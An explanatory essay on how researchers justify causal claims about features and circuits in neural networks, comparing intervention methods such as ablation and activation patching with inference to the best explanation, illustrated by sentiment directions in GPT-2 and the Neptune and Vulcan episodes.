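# Justifying causal claims about features and circuits in neural networks: explanatory role and intervention

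## What a causal claim about a feature or circuit asserts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. For example, nobody wrote the procedure a language model uses to recognise a hostile film review, so researchers who want to know it have to find it.

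*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out a few working assumptions that most researchers in the field share. They assume that networks store the values of internal variables, known as features, in the numbers they compute, that successive layers combine these features in structured circuits, and that the circuits together carry out algorithms that people can describe, at least to some degree. Researchers therefore typically report that a feature "drives" a behaviour or that a circuit "computes" a function. These causal claims are ambiguous. "Drives" can mean anything from a reliable correlation to a full account of how the network reaches its answer, and evidence that supports the weak reading may fall far short of supporting the strong one.

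### Layers, features and the tools for studying them

A neural network transforms its input in stages called *layers*. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes at a layer for a given input. A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and at every layer it computes a long list of activations for each token.

Most current language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer.

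Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, so researchers look for *features* to study instead of single neurons. A feature is a direction or subspace of activations proposed as a variable the network uses. If the activations at one position are a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, the value of a feature is how far the point lies along the feature's direction.

Researchers define "feature" differently. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require that a feature both predict a concept and causally affect its expression, so calling something a feature already makes a causal claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, count any subspace as a feature, and whether it means anything has to be tested by experiment. Their usage is safer because it doesn't assume what the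 experiments are meant to test. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that people also use "feature" for a property of the text, such as positive sentiment, when they mean the internal direction that represents it. Philosophers call the internal direction the vehicle and the property its content.

A *circuit* is a small part of a network's computational graph, proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them.

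*Observational evidence* comes from recording activations and outputs without changing the computation. One tool for gathering it is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. For example, a researcher collects activations from reviews already labelled positive or negative and trains the classifier to tell them apart. Another is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second model trained without labels to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The researcher then looks at the texts on which each direction is active and tries to name that direction.

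Other tools rely on *interventions*, which set an internal quantity to a chosen value and let the rest of the computation run. *Ablation* removes a component or feature, for example by setting it to zero or to its mean over many texts. *Activation patching* replaces an activation with the one the network produced on another input. For example, a researcher can run the network on a hostile review but replace one activation with its value from a friendly review. *Steering* adds an adjustable amount of a feature's direction to the activations to change the output.

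### Four claims about one feature

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used nearly all of these tools to look for a sentiment feature in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models much smaller than current ones. They wrote short film reviews from a template, in which the reviewer either finds a movie incredible and enjoys it or finds it horrible and hates it, and cut each review off just before the verdict. They recorded the activations at the adjectives and used five different methods to fit a direction that separates good from bad. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 72.6% between any two (100% means the same direction) and at most 2.4% between any of them and a random direction.

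The weakest claim about such a direction is an *information claim*, which says that the property can be read from the activations. If s is the sentiment and h is the activations, then p(s | h) ≠ p(s), meaning that knowing the activations changes the probability of the sentiment. Tigges and colleagues selected the tokens in ordinary web text with the most extreme values along each direction and asked GPT-4, a much larger model, to judge their sentiment. The direction and GPT-4 agreed on 78% to 89% of the tokens, depending on the fitting method, though the human check on GPT-4's labels was cursory. This agreement does not show whether the network uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require.

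A *causal relevance claim* is the stronger claim that changing the feature changes the behaviour. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(h := h′) means setting h to the value h′, as opposed to observing that it has that value. The claim is that the output's probabilities under do(h := h′) differ from its ordinary probabilities.

The evidence for sentiment is good. Tigges and colleagues swapped only the value along a sentiment direction between pairs of real reviews. With their most effective direction, this reversed one Pythia model's classification in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. They also ablated the direction at every token and layer of a larger Pythia model, using only reviews it had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, a loss of 76% of the model's advantage over guessing, while ablating random directions had an effect of less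 than one per cent. However, the size of the effect depends heavily on the direction chosen. The most effective direction came from a method that searches for the direction that makes the swap work best (on the template reviews, not the real ones), and a direction found by simple clustering reversed only 14.8% of classifications.

A feature can affect the answer in more than one way. A *causal role claim* is a claim that the feature performs a particular step in the computation. For example, consider two accounts of how the network processes the film reviews. In the first, attention heads near the end of the text attend directly to "horrible" and "hated". In the second, the network first gathers a clause's sentiment at a neutral token, such as the comma that ends the clause, and later heads read it from there. Under both accounts, ablating the sentiment direction everywhere should harm the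 network's performance, so that experiment can't distinguish between them.

An ablation at the commas alone can test whether the network stores a summary of sentiment there. Tigges and colleagues found that it accounted for 18 of the 38 percentage points lost, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. They ran a sharper test on short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. With the attention patterns frozen, they swapped the words before each comma but left the comma's activations alone, and the gap between the network's scores for the right and wrong endings shrank by 38%. Swapping only the commas shrank it by 37%. So about half of the effect runs through a stored summary. This approach meets the standard Hu and colleagues set for a role claim, which is to state the operation and derive from it where an effect should and should not appear.

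The strongest claim is a *mechanism claim*, that the unmodified network produces the behaviour through the stated features and dependencies. Williams and colleagues adopt the philosophers' definition of a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. A list of roles leaves out that organisation. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in a motor area in both halves of its brain predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the area in one half, its activity soon recovered; when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Either half was enough on its own, and the experimenters discovered how the two were related, since each could restore the other's activity.

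The matching claim for film reviews concerns nine attention heads in the smallest GPT-2. According to Tigges and colleagues, these heads pick out the adjective and the verb, write their sentiment to the last occurrence of the word "movie", and then read from all three places to produce the verdict. Patching the whole circuit at the adjective and verb reversed 97% of verdicts. Patching only along the sentiment direction there reversed 58.3%, so the sentiment feature accounts for most of the circuit's effect and something else accounts for the rest. Tigges and colleagues say that they probably missed some circuitry and that they studied attention heads almost to the exclusion of MLPs. It is fair to conclude that these heads and this feature account for much of the model's verdict on this template, but not that they explain how GPT-2 judges sentiment in general.

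Claims that could be read as stronger than the method supports seem to be common in interpretability papers. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read this way. The figure is uncertain because they inferred the strength of a claim from verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", which authors may use out of habit.

### What is hidden in a network that anyone can read

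Causal claims about features and circuits require inference, even though a researcher with access to a network can read every weight and activation without measurement error and repeat any run exactly. The causal structure at the level of weights and activations is also known. The input is a⁽⁰⁾, each layer l computes a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), and the last layer gives the output. The researcher can inspect every function f⁽ˡ⁾. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the situation to that of a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will but still did not understand the weather.

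Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the physical implementation of a computation, the algorithm it carries out, and the goal it serves. We have the full implementation of a neural network, but we lack knowledge of its algorithm. The algorithm runs on higher-level variables, which a list of activations does not identify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these variables "unseen entities that we must posit and discover".

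The sentiment feature shows that even complete measurements of a network's activations can leave open which variables it computes with. Tigges and colleagues found one direction that runs from negative to positive sentiment and another that marks whether a word is emotionally charged at all. Call the charge direction x and the sentiment direction y. Then x + y is a direction for positive sentiment and x − y is one for negative sentiment, and we can recover x and y from these two. The network might therefore compute with charge and sentiment, or with positive and negative sentiment as separate variables. Both pairs span the same plane and describe every activation in it equally well. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the distinction is not well defined. Someone who disagrees would have to appeal to something beyond these measurements, such as which pair the later layers treat separately.

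The known graph does give the layers an order. Within a single forward pass, the run from input to output, a later layer cannot affect an earlier one. So if the sentiment value in layer 6 correlates with the verdict, the verdict did not cause the sentiment value. In most sciences, ruling out such backward causation takes work. When a model writes at length, each word it produces becomes input to the next pass, so later layers in one pass can affect earlier layers in the next.

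A feature that comes before the output and predicts it may still share an earlier cause with it. Joshi and colleagues note that activations at some layer may predict that a model will refuse a request only because earlier layers encode another concept that affects both. In the film reviews, an early layer might detect the word "horrible" and pass it on to the sentiment direction and also, by a separate route, to the output. The direction would then predict the verdict without contributing to it. Transformers have many such routes. Barez and colleagues write the residual stream at any layer as the sum of the input's initial representation and everything that heads and MLPs have added so far. What an early layer adds can therefore reach the last layer without passing through any feature in between.

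### Two positions on what justifies the claim

One way to justify the claim that the network uses a sentiment feature is to reason as physicists do about electrons. Nobody has seen an electron, but physicists believe in them because theories that include them explain so much. Philosophers call this *inference to the best explanation* (IBE), which means accepting a hypothesis because, if true, it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. On this view, belief in a feature is justified if the feature is part of the best overall explanation of what the network does. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, holds that certain properties of explanations, called *explanatory virtues*, are reliable indicators of truth and therefore good reasons to prefer one theory to another. Simplicity and unification are familiar candidates.

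The film-review results could support such an argument. Directions fitted to a few dozen English adjectives also activate on emotional words in a French translation of *Harry Potter*. In sentences such as "You never fail", the value along these directions at the negated word usually changes sign between the early and late layers. The hypothesis of a sentiment variable explains both findings as well as the patching and ablation results, whereas a sceptic needs a separate explanation for each. Philosophers have long disputed whether explaining all the results is a reason to think a hypothesis is true.

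People who justify causal claims by their explanatory role also use interventions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for saying that activations represent a property: the activations carry information about it, removing that information harms performance, and inserting the information where it does not belong makes the network err in a predictable way. The second and third conditions require interventions. They also want the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer, since a different algorithm could produce the same outputs. But they treat the result of an intervention as one more fact that the best explanation should account for.

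The other position is that only an intervention justifies causal language, because nothing else can distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it. If the word "horrible" affects the verdict by a route that bypasses the sentiment direction, every recording will look the same as if the direction caused the verdict. But changing the direction while leaving the early layers alone will not change the verdict.

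Joshi and colleagues defend this view with Pearl's ladder, which ranks three kinds of questions from lowest to highest: those about association, about the effects of interventions, and about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. A probe that predicts refusal shows that refusal is decodable from that layer. Inducing refusal by changing the activations shows that the change works under the conditions tested, but they insist that it does not show that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism. It also leaves open what counts as a proper intervention on a feature, and they ask researchers to specify the intended class of interventions in advance.

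Several positions fall between these two. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) observes that interpretability papers usually call a method "causal" when it forces a component to a value it would not naturally take on that input. It also considers a broader definition of mechanistic work, which would admit correlational methods but lower the average standard of faithfulness. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge a proposed one by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a LessWrong forum post, accepts the interventionist's tools but argues that someone has to decide what "truthfulness" or "sentiment" covers before anyone can intervene on it, and that only human judgement of examples can check that decision.

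## How inference to the best explanation reaches what cannot be observed

An astronomer who finds that the light of many stars is shifted towards red may conclude that the stars are moving away from the Earth, although she has never measured their motion. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2000), calls this a vertical inference, from observations to something unobserved that would explain them. Many other scientific inferences only extend a pattern, as when she expects the same shift in the next star. The claim that a network uses a sentiment variable also rests on a vertical inference, since researchers record activations and verdicts and infer from them a step in an algorithm.

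### From a surprising fact to an accepted hypothesis

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word "abduction" for this kind of reasoning. In his schema, we observe a surprising fact C, and if A were true, C would not be surprising, so we have reason to suspect A, though not yet to accept it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, he saw abduction as a way of forming hypotheses, which scientists then test by deriving predictions and checking them. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the schema can't produce a new idea, because someone must already have thought of A to state the second premise.

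Gilbert Harman named the modern version in his 1965 article "The Inference to the Best Explanation", which treats explaining the evidence well as a reason to accept a hypothesis, not just to test it. The textbook rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) states it, starts from evidence E and candidate explanations H₁, …, Hₙ. We rank the candidates by how well each would explain E if it were true, and accept the top one as true. Lipton adds that the candidates have to compete, because scientists accept several explanations when they are compatible with each other. The winner also has to be good enough, because scientists sometimes accept none of the explanations on offer.

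"Best" could mean the most probable explanation or the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true. Lipton calls these the likeliest and the loveliest. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is very probably true but gives almost no understanding. If "best" meant likeliest, IBE would amount to accepting whatever is most probably true, which doesn't help scientists find out what that is. Lipton therefore takes "best" to mean loveliest. IBE is then the substantial claim that the understanding a hypothesis would provide is a guide to whether it is true.

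Lipton suggests that scope, precision, mechanism, unification and simplicity make an explanation lovely. He admits that nobody has an uncontroversial analysis of unification or simplicity, and that the same hypothesis may look simple in one formulation and complex in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people sometimes grossly overrated the probability of simpler explanations.

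Another part of loveliness, and one that is easier to define, is citing a cause that made the difference, since we usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Lipton's example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician who investigated childbed fever in a hospital with two maternity wards. Almost all the cases were in the first ward. Overcrowding, poor diet or some influence in the district could have caused the fever, but none of these differed between the wards. Medical students, though, came straight from autopsies to examine women only in the first ward. Semmelweis inferred that the students were infecting the women and had them disinfect their hands, after which the first ward's cases fell. His hypothesis explained both why the wards had differed and why cases fell after the students began disinfecting their hands.

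A critic could reply that Semmelweis was just using John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares cases that differ in one respect, and that explanatory considerations played no part in his inference. Lipton answers that the hypotheses scientists judge likeliest also tend to be the loveliest, which would be a strange coincidence unless scientists were using loveliness as a guide to likeliness. This is a reasonable account of how scientists think, but it doesn't show that lovely hypotheses tend to be true. Lipton doubts that IBE can be used to show this, although he adds that every other method of induction has the same problem justifying itself.

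### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers cannot change the solar system the way Semmelweis could change what the students did, so their successes and failures show how far IBE can go without intervention.

In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was departing from its calculated orbit. The calculation assumed that Newton's law of gravity was correct and that there were no further planets, so either assumption could be wrong. One suggestion at the time was that gravity stops following Newton's inverse-square law exactly beyond Saturn. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently inferred that an unseen eighth planet was pulling on Uranus. Le Verrier calculated where it should be, and in 1846 an observer in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that place, as a book review on the website Fourmilab recounts.

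The inference was less accurate than this suggests. As Smith explains in *Closing the Loop*, a history of the evidence for Newtonian gravity, the deviations of Uranus did not determine both the new planet's mass and its distance. Both astronomers proposed a clearly elliptical orbit, while Neptune's is almost circular, and both made the planet much too heavy. They got its position right mostly because the observations happened to cover the years around 1821, when Uranus passed Neptune. Smith thinks the disc astronomers saw through the telescope was stronger evidence than the calculations that the cause was a planet.

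Mercury's orbit also had an unexplained motion. Its perihelion, the point closest to the sun, slowly moves around the sun, and the pull of the other planets accounts for most of this motion but not all of it. Norton (2016), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, gives the remainder as roughly 40 seconds of arc per century, or about a ninetieth of a degree. In 1859 Le Verrier reasoned as he had before and inferred unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit, either a planet, which people named Vulcan, or a group of asteroids. According to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, he urged astronomers to follow every spot they saw on the sun, however small, in case it was one of these bodies passing in front. A simplified calculation in *The Mercury Puzzle* shows that a single planet at a fifth of the Earth's distance from the sun would need about 13% of the Earth's mass and would be large enough to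 see in transit. Nobody found one. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, predicts the unexplained motion with no extra matter and no adjustable numbers.

Le Verrier's reasoning took the same form both times, and he arguably had more reason for confidence the second time, since the method had already led to the discovery of a planet. General relativity also did not win by being the lovelier explanation. Hugo von Seeliger had proposed that the matter responsible for the zodiacal light, a faint glow in the night sky, was disturbing Mercury. Norton argues that if this matter had been massive enough, the elegance of Einstein's theory would not have saved it. In the Science News article *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy*, the astronomer Ofer Lahav and the philosopher Michela Massimi say it is never clear in such cases whether to revise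 the main theory or the background assumptions, such as the number of planets.

Evidence beyond the original anomaly distinguished Neptune from Vulcan. Smith says that a proposed cause has to be robust, meaning that it makes differences besides the one that led people to propose it. Neptune appeared as a disc in telescopes. Earlier astronomers had recorded it and mistaken it for a star, and their records helped to fix its orbit. It also had a moon, which allowed astronomers to work out its mass, and a previously unnoticed effect on Saturn. Vulcan should have crossed the face of the sun, but it never did. So purely observational evidence can distinguish a real hidden cause from an imaginary one, as long as the hypothesis has further consequences that someone can check.

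### The best of a bad lot

From 1859 to 1915, astronomers could rank Vulcan, the asteroids, Seeliger's matter and various amendments to Newton's law, but the explanation physicists now accept was not on their list. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of IBE, objected more generally that we may be choosing the best of a bad lot. The textbook rule is to infer the best of the explanations we have thought of. This is reliable only if the true explanation is usually among them, and van Fraassen sees no reason to think that people have a gift for coming up with it.

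Lipton once suggested adding to the list the hypothesis that none of the other candidates is true, which guarantees that the list contains the truth. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this hypothesis makes no definite predictions and explains nothing, so we can't compare it with the others. In 1860 it would have been the right answer about Mercury's orbit, but astronomers looking for the best explanation would have chosen the planet Vulcan instead.

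Another reply is to accept the best explanation only if it is also good in its own right. Alan Musgrave requires it to be satisfactory, and Lipton requires it to be good enough. This blocks the inference when every candidate is poor, but nobody has given a criterion for "good enough". It is hard to think of a reasonable criterion that the Vulcan hypothesis would have failed in 1859, since it offered a mechanism, fitted an established theory and followed the successful prediction of Neptune.

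Theo Kuipers instead changes the conclusion to say that the best hypothesis is closer to the truth than its listed rivals, because comparing a few hypotheses can show only how they stand relative to each other. Norton similarly separates preferring one hypothesis to a rival from accepting it outright. He notes that Einstein and his contemporaries did only the first when they discussed Mercury's motion. By then the astronomer Erwin Freundlich had surveyed four attempts to explain the motion and concluded that they all failed, yet Einstein described his own result as an important confirmation of general relativity and did not claim that it established the theory.

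Even a comparison of rival explanations can go wrong if it relies on a false assumption. In 1897 J. J. Thomson argued that cathode rays, the beams produced by a high voltage in an evacuated tube, are streams of charged particles and not waves in the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled. His evidence was that a uniform magnetic field bends the rays into a circle. Waves bend when their speed varies from place to place, as light does when it enters glass, but a uniform field wouldn't cause such variation. Norton points out that the argument assumed a field could bend a wave only by varying its speed. Quantum mechanics later provided another way, and electrons turned out to behave as both waves and particles. Thomson was right that the rays carry charged particles, but he ruled out waves only because he didn't know a field could bend them in this other way.

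In *There Are No Bad Lots*, Davey argues that the objection refutes only poorly formulated versions of IBE. That seems right about the textbook rule, and the comparative versions survive, but they support only weaker conclusions. A researcher who reports that a circuit computes a function is claiming more than that this circuit is a better guess than the others she tried.

Van Fraassen has two further objections, both about probability. One is that a theory that explains more usually says more, and so has more ways of being false. "An unseen planet with this mass and this orbit is pulling on Uranus" explains the deviations in more detail than "an unseen planet is pulling on Uranus", but it can't be more probable. Le Verrier was right about the shorter claim and wrong about the longer one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the point is obvious only when one theory contains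 the other. Special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory make the same predictions, and most physicists and philosophers think relativity explains them better, but it isn't clear in what sense relativity has more ways of being false. This answers the objection for genuine rivals, but the objection still matters when someone adds detail to a claim. For example, the claim that nine particular attention heads produce GPT-2's verdicts can't be more probable than the claim that some of its heads do.

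The other objection concerns Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a hypothesis's probability in the light of evidence. If IBE yields the same probabilities as the theorem, we don't need IBE. If it gives lovely hypotheses a bonus, someone who follows it may accept a series of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Lipton replies that the theorem needs inputs, such as how probable the hypothesis was beforehand, and that explanatory considerations can supply them. Other defenders accept the conflict and argue that a rule with a bonus may assign a high probability to the true hypothesis sooner, which could be worth some lost bets. Lipton's reply removes the conflict, but we still need a reason to think that a lovely hypothesis was more probable to begin with.

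### Accepting a theory without believing in its hidden entities

Van Fraassen's view, constructive empiricism, is that we can accept a theory as empirically adequate without believing all of it. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true, including things nobody has observed yet. He will trust a good theory's predictions for next year, so he isn't a sceptic about induction in general, but he suspends belief about the unobservable entities the theory describes.

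A constructive empiricist can believe in Neptune because people can see planets, but that reason doesn't extend to electrons. This weakens a simple defence of IBE, given by several philosophers, that counts its successes. On this defence, each time scientists infer something on explanatory grounds and later find it, we gain a little more reason to trust the method, just as each black raven gives us a little more reason to think that all ravens are black. The defence doesn't use IBE to support IBE, but we would have to count failures like Vulcan as well as successes like Neptune. And any success we confirm by looking involves something observable, so van Fraassen can grant every such success and still ask why the method should work for things nobody can see.

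A more direct reply is that two theories can make exactly the same predictions while one explains them better, as with relativity and Lorentz's ether theory. If explanation is a guide to truth, we can choose between such theories, and the constructive empiricist is wrong to stop at the predictions. However, van Fraassen disputes that explanation is a guide to truth. The reply shows that someone who already trusts IBE can consistently believe in electrons, but it gives van Fraassen no new reason to trust IBE.

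### Miracles, false theories and base rates

The best-known attempt to give him one is the *no-miracles argument*, which Hilary Putnam made famous. It goes as follows:

1. A certain theory has made many varied predictions, and they have come true.
2. If the theory is at least approximately true, this is what we should expect.
3. If it is not even approximately true, its success would be a miracle.
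4. So the best explanation of its success is that it is approximately true, and we should believe that it is.

The last step is itself an inference to the best explanation, so the argument relies on the method it is supposed to defend. Richard Boyd's version does too. He argues that scientists rely on accepted theories whenever they design experiments, that their methods work remarkably well, and that the best explanation for this success is that the theories are approximately true. Since scientists reached most of those theories by IBE, he concludes that IBE is reliable.

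Stathis Psillos replies that an argument may use a rule to reach a conclusion about that rule, provided that using the rule doesn't guarantee a conclusion in its favour. Boyd's argument meets this condition, because the best explanation of scientific success might have been something other than truth. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary community that always infers the worst explanation. Its theories fail constantly, and the worst explanation of this is that its method is reliable, so that is what the community concludes. Psillos excludes this case by requiring that we have no reason to doubt the rule beforehand, but van Fraassen thinks he has reasons to doubt inference to the best explanation. Psillos says that the argument can reassure people who already trust the rule but doesn't have to convince anyone else.

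Larry Laudan objected to premise 3 in 1981, arguing that many past theories were successful but false, so we should expect today's successful theories to turn out false as well. Philosophers call this argument the *pessimistic induction*. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, passed two centuries of increasingly precise tests before Einstein's replaced it.

Smith's history suggests a partial answer. Astronomers mostly used Newton's theory to find out what else was in the solar system. They calculated an orbit, looked for a discrepancy, traced it to a source such as Neptune, then added that source to the calculation and looked for the next, smaller discrepancy. General relativity replaced Newton's theory without overturning the sources astronomers had already identified or the differences each was known to make, such as Neptune's pull on Uranus. This supports believing in specific causes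 that have passed independent checks, even if the theory that led to them may later be replaced. It gives less support to a theory as a whole, and none to a cause like Vulcan that never passed such a check.

The argument also has a logical problem, which Colin Howson raised in 2000 and defended again in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument* (2013). Consider a test for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test always detects the disease, but it also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If 1,000 people take it, we should expect one true positive and about 50 false ones, so someone who tests positive has only a 2% chance of being ill. *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* reports that when psychologists asked people a question like this, the most common answer was 95%. That answer would be right only if half the population had the disease. People who give it are ignoring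 the base rate, which is the share of the population that has the disease.

Howson thinks the no-miracles argument makes the same mistake, with success as the test and truth as the disease. Suppose scientists have proposed 1,000 theories, of which ten are approximately true. All ten succeed, and so do 5% of the false ones, which is about 50 theories. Then only ten of the 60 successful theories, or 17%, are approximately true, even though false theories rarely succeed. To get a higher percentage, the realist has to assume that true theories are more common, but how common they are is part of what she and her opponent disagree about.

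Dawid and Hartmann (2017), in *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, offer a repair. In *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?* (2025), Nyström sets out how it works. Let T mean that a theory is approximately true and S that it is successful, and suppose that a false theory succeeds with a probability below some small number k. The overall success rate is then

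P(S) = P(S | T) P(T) + P(S | ¬T) P(¬T).

The first term can't be larger than P(T), and the second is smaller than k, so P(T) > P(S) − k. We can try to count the successful theories in a field even though we can't count the true ones, and if enough theories succeed, they can't all be false. By the same reasoning, the probability that a successful theory is true, P(T | S), is greater than 1 − k / P(S).

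In the field above, only 6% of theories succeed. With k at 5%, the repair guarantees almost nothing, as it should. Suppose instead that 240 of the 1,000 theories succeed. Then at least 19% of all the theories must be approximately true, and a successful theory has at least a 79% chance of being approximately true. The realist gets this result from the success rate without assuming a base rate.

The repair makes the argument valid, but the argument still needs the assumption about k. Suppose that false theories succeed almost 20% of the time. A success rate of 24% would then guarantee only a 17% chance that a successful theory is true. Laudan's historical cases matter here because each false theory that succeeded is a reason to raise k. Florian Boge adds that theories in the same field often contradict one another. If a field has ten equally large groups of theories and no two groups can both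 be right, at most a tenth of the theories are true, however many succeed. Nyström replies that a high success rate in such a field is evidence against a small k but leaves the calculation intact. That is correct, but the realist then loses a premise she needs, that k is small.

Critics also doubt that anyone can list all the theories scientists have considered in a field, or agree on which ones succeeded. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, rejects the comparison with a disease test altogether, because scientists don't pick theories at random and may well be better than chance at choosing true ones. But as Nyström notes, even if they are, we still don't know how many true theories there are to choose from. The repaired argument makes a reasonable case in a field where false hypotheses rarely pass the tests and a fair share of hypotheses do pass, which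 has to be checked empirically for each field.

### What changes when the hidden system is a neural network

The bad-lot objection applies to networks as much as to planets, because the candidates are only the explanations researchers have thought of. For some questions, researchers can avoid the problem by trying every possibility. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, so a researcher can test each one to find which single head matters most for a verdict. But there is no list of everything a head might be computing. Someone who never considers that the model might store a clause's sentiment at a comma will explain the film reviews in some other way, and her best explanation may fit her results quite well even if it is wrong.

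Constructive empiricism applies differently to neural networks, because the only thing we cannot observe is which variables the network computes with. A constructive empiricist could accept the sentiment direction as part of an account that fits every activation and output, without claiming that the network uses a single sentiment variable rather than separate variables for positive and negative.

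Independent checks are also much easier with neural networks. Le Verrier had to wait for someone to search the right part of the sky with a telescope, or for a spot to cross the sun. A researcher with a hypothesis about a feature can work out what else it implies and run the network on new inputs the same afternoon. She can also edit the hidden quantities. Researchers routinely ablate features, whereas no astronomer could remove Neptune to see whether Uranus returned to its calculated orbit. Philosophers such as Ian Hacking and Nancy Cartwright have argued that causal knowledge of this sort can justify belief in an entity even when the theory around it is in doubt.

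What a researcher can discover still depends on which operations she tries. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but we can with a magnet. Similarly, they say, to find out whether a model represents sentiment and topic separately, we need cases in which one changes and the other stays the same. A researcher who used only film reviews written from a template could read and edit every activation and still not know whether her sentiment direction would work on a restaurant review.

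## Scoring rival explanations of a network by their explanatory virtues

Lipton listed qualities that make an explanation lovely but gave no way to measure them, so two researchers who prefer different circuits can each claim to have the lovelier explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to settle such disputes by defining the explanatory virtues mathematically. They mention a case where two teams gave seemingly valid explanations of the same network that relied on incompatible mechanisms.

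Under their framework, an explanation must meet four conditions before anyone compares its virtues with a rival's. It must describe the network rather than the software around it, refer only to things that exist in the network, trace a causal chain without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out false. The virtues come from Bayesian probability theory and from writings on science by the historian Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher Carl Hempel.

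### The formulas

Most of the virtues depend on how probable an explanation E makes some data x. *Accuracy* is P(x | E), where x is the data that researchers fitted E to. Its logarithm is easier to work with, and logarithms to base 2 give a score in bits. For example, suppose an explanation predicts a network's verdicts on 100 film reviews and gets 97 right. If it gave every prediction a probability of 100%, a single mistake would reduce its accuracy to zero, so it has to allow for error. If it gives each predicted verdict a probability of 97%, its log accuracy is

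97 log₂ 0.97 + 3 log₂ 0.03 ≈ −19.4 bits.

Assigning a probability of 50% to every verdict scores −100 bits, and scores closer to zero are better. A claim such as "these nine heads produce the verdict" doesn't include probabilities, so someone has to supply them before anyone can score it.

*Precision* is the expected log accuracy of E over the possible data, assuming E is true. "Dropped objects fall" is less precise than "dropped objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared", because it rules out less. A more precise explanation can achieve higher accuracy, but it is also more likely to be wrong.

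*Fruitfulness* is P(x_new | E), the accuracy of explanation E on data that nobody had when E was devised. General relativity was fruitful because Einstein used it to predict how far the sun would bend starlight, and Arthur Eddington's measurements during the 1919 eclipse supported the prediction. The sentiment hypothesis showed some fruitfulness when directions fitted to English adjectives also responded to emotional words in French.

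*Simplicity* has three rival definitions: the number of entities the explanation mentions, the number of bits it takes to write down given what the reader already knows, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can give different results. Suppose one SAE describes an activation with two directions from a dictionary of 1,000, and another uses a single direction from a dictionary of a million. The second description mentions fewer entities, but both are about 20 bits long, because each direction takes about 10 bits to pick out in the first dictionary and about 20 in the second (ignoring how much of each direction they use). *Evaluating Explanations* reports that when Ayonrinde and two colleagues judged SAEs by description length instead of by the number of active features, they avoided the unwanted splitting of features into narrower ones and gained a principled way to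 choose the size of the dictionary.

An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small edit to it would raise the score

log P(x | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is its complexity in bits. Imagine that someone patches the explanation of the film reviews by listing the three verdicts it got wrong. All 100 predictions are now correct, so log accuracy rises by 19.4 bits. But it takes seven bits to identify one review out of 100, so the list adds 21 bits of complexity and the patched explanation scores slightly worse.

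Deutsch's example is a Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter visits the underworld. The myth would predict the same winters with other gods, whereas changing the tilt of the Earth's axis would change the predicted seasons. The formula doesn't quite capture this difference, because swapping the gods doesn't change the score. To exclude the myth, the definition would have to require that every small edit makes the score worse.

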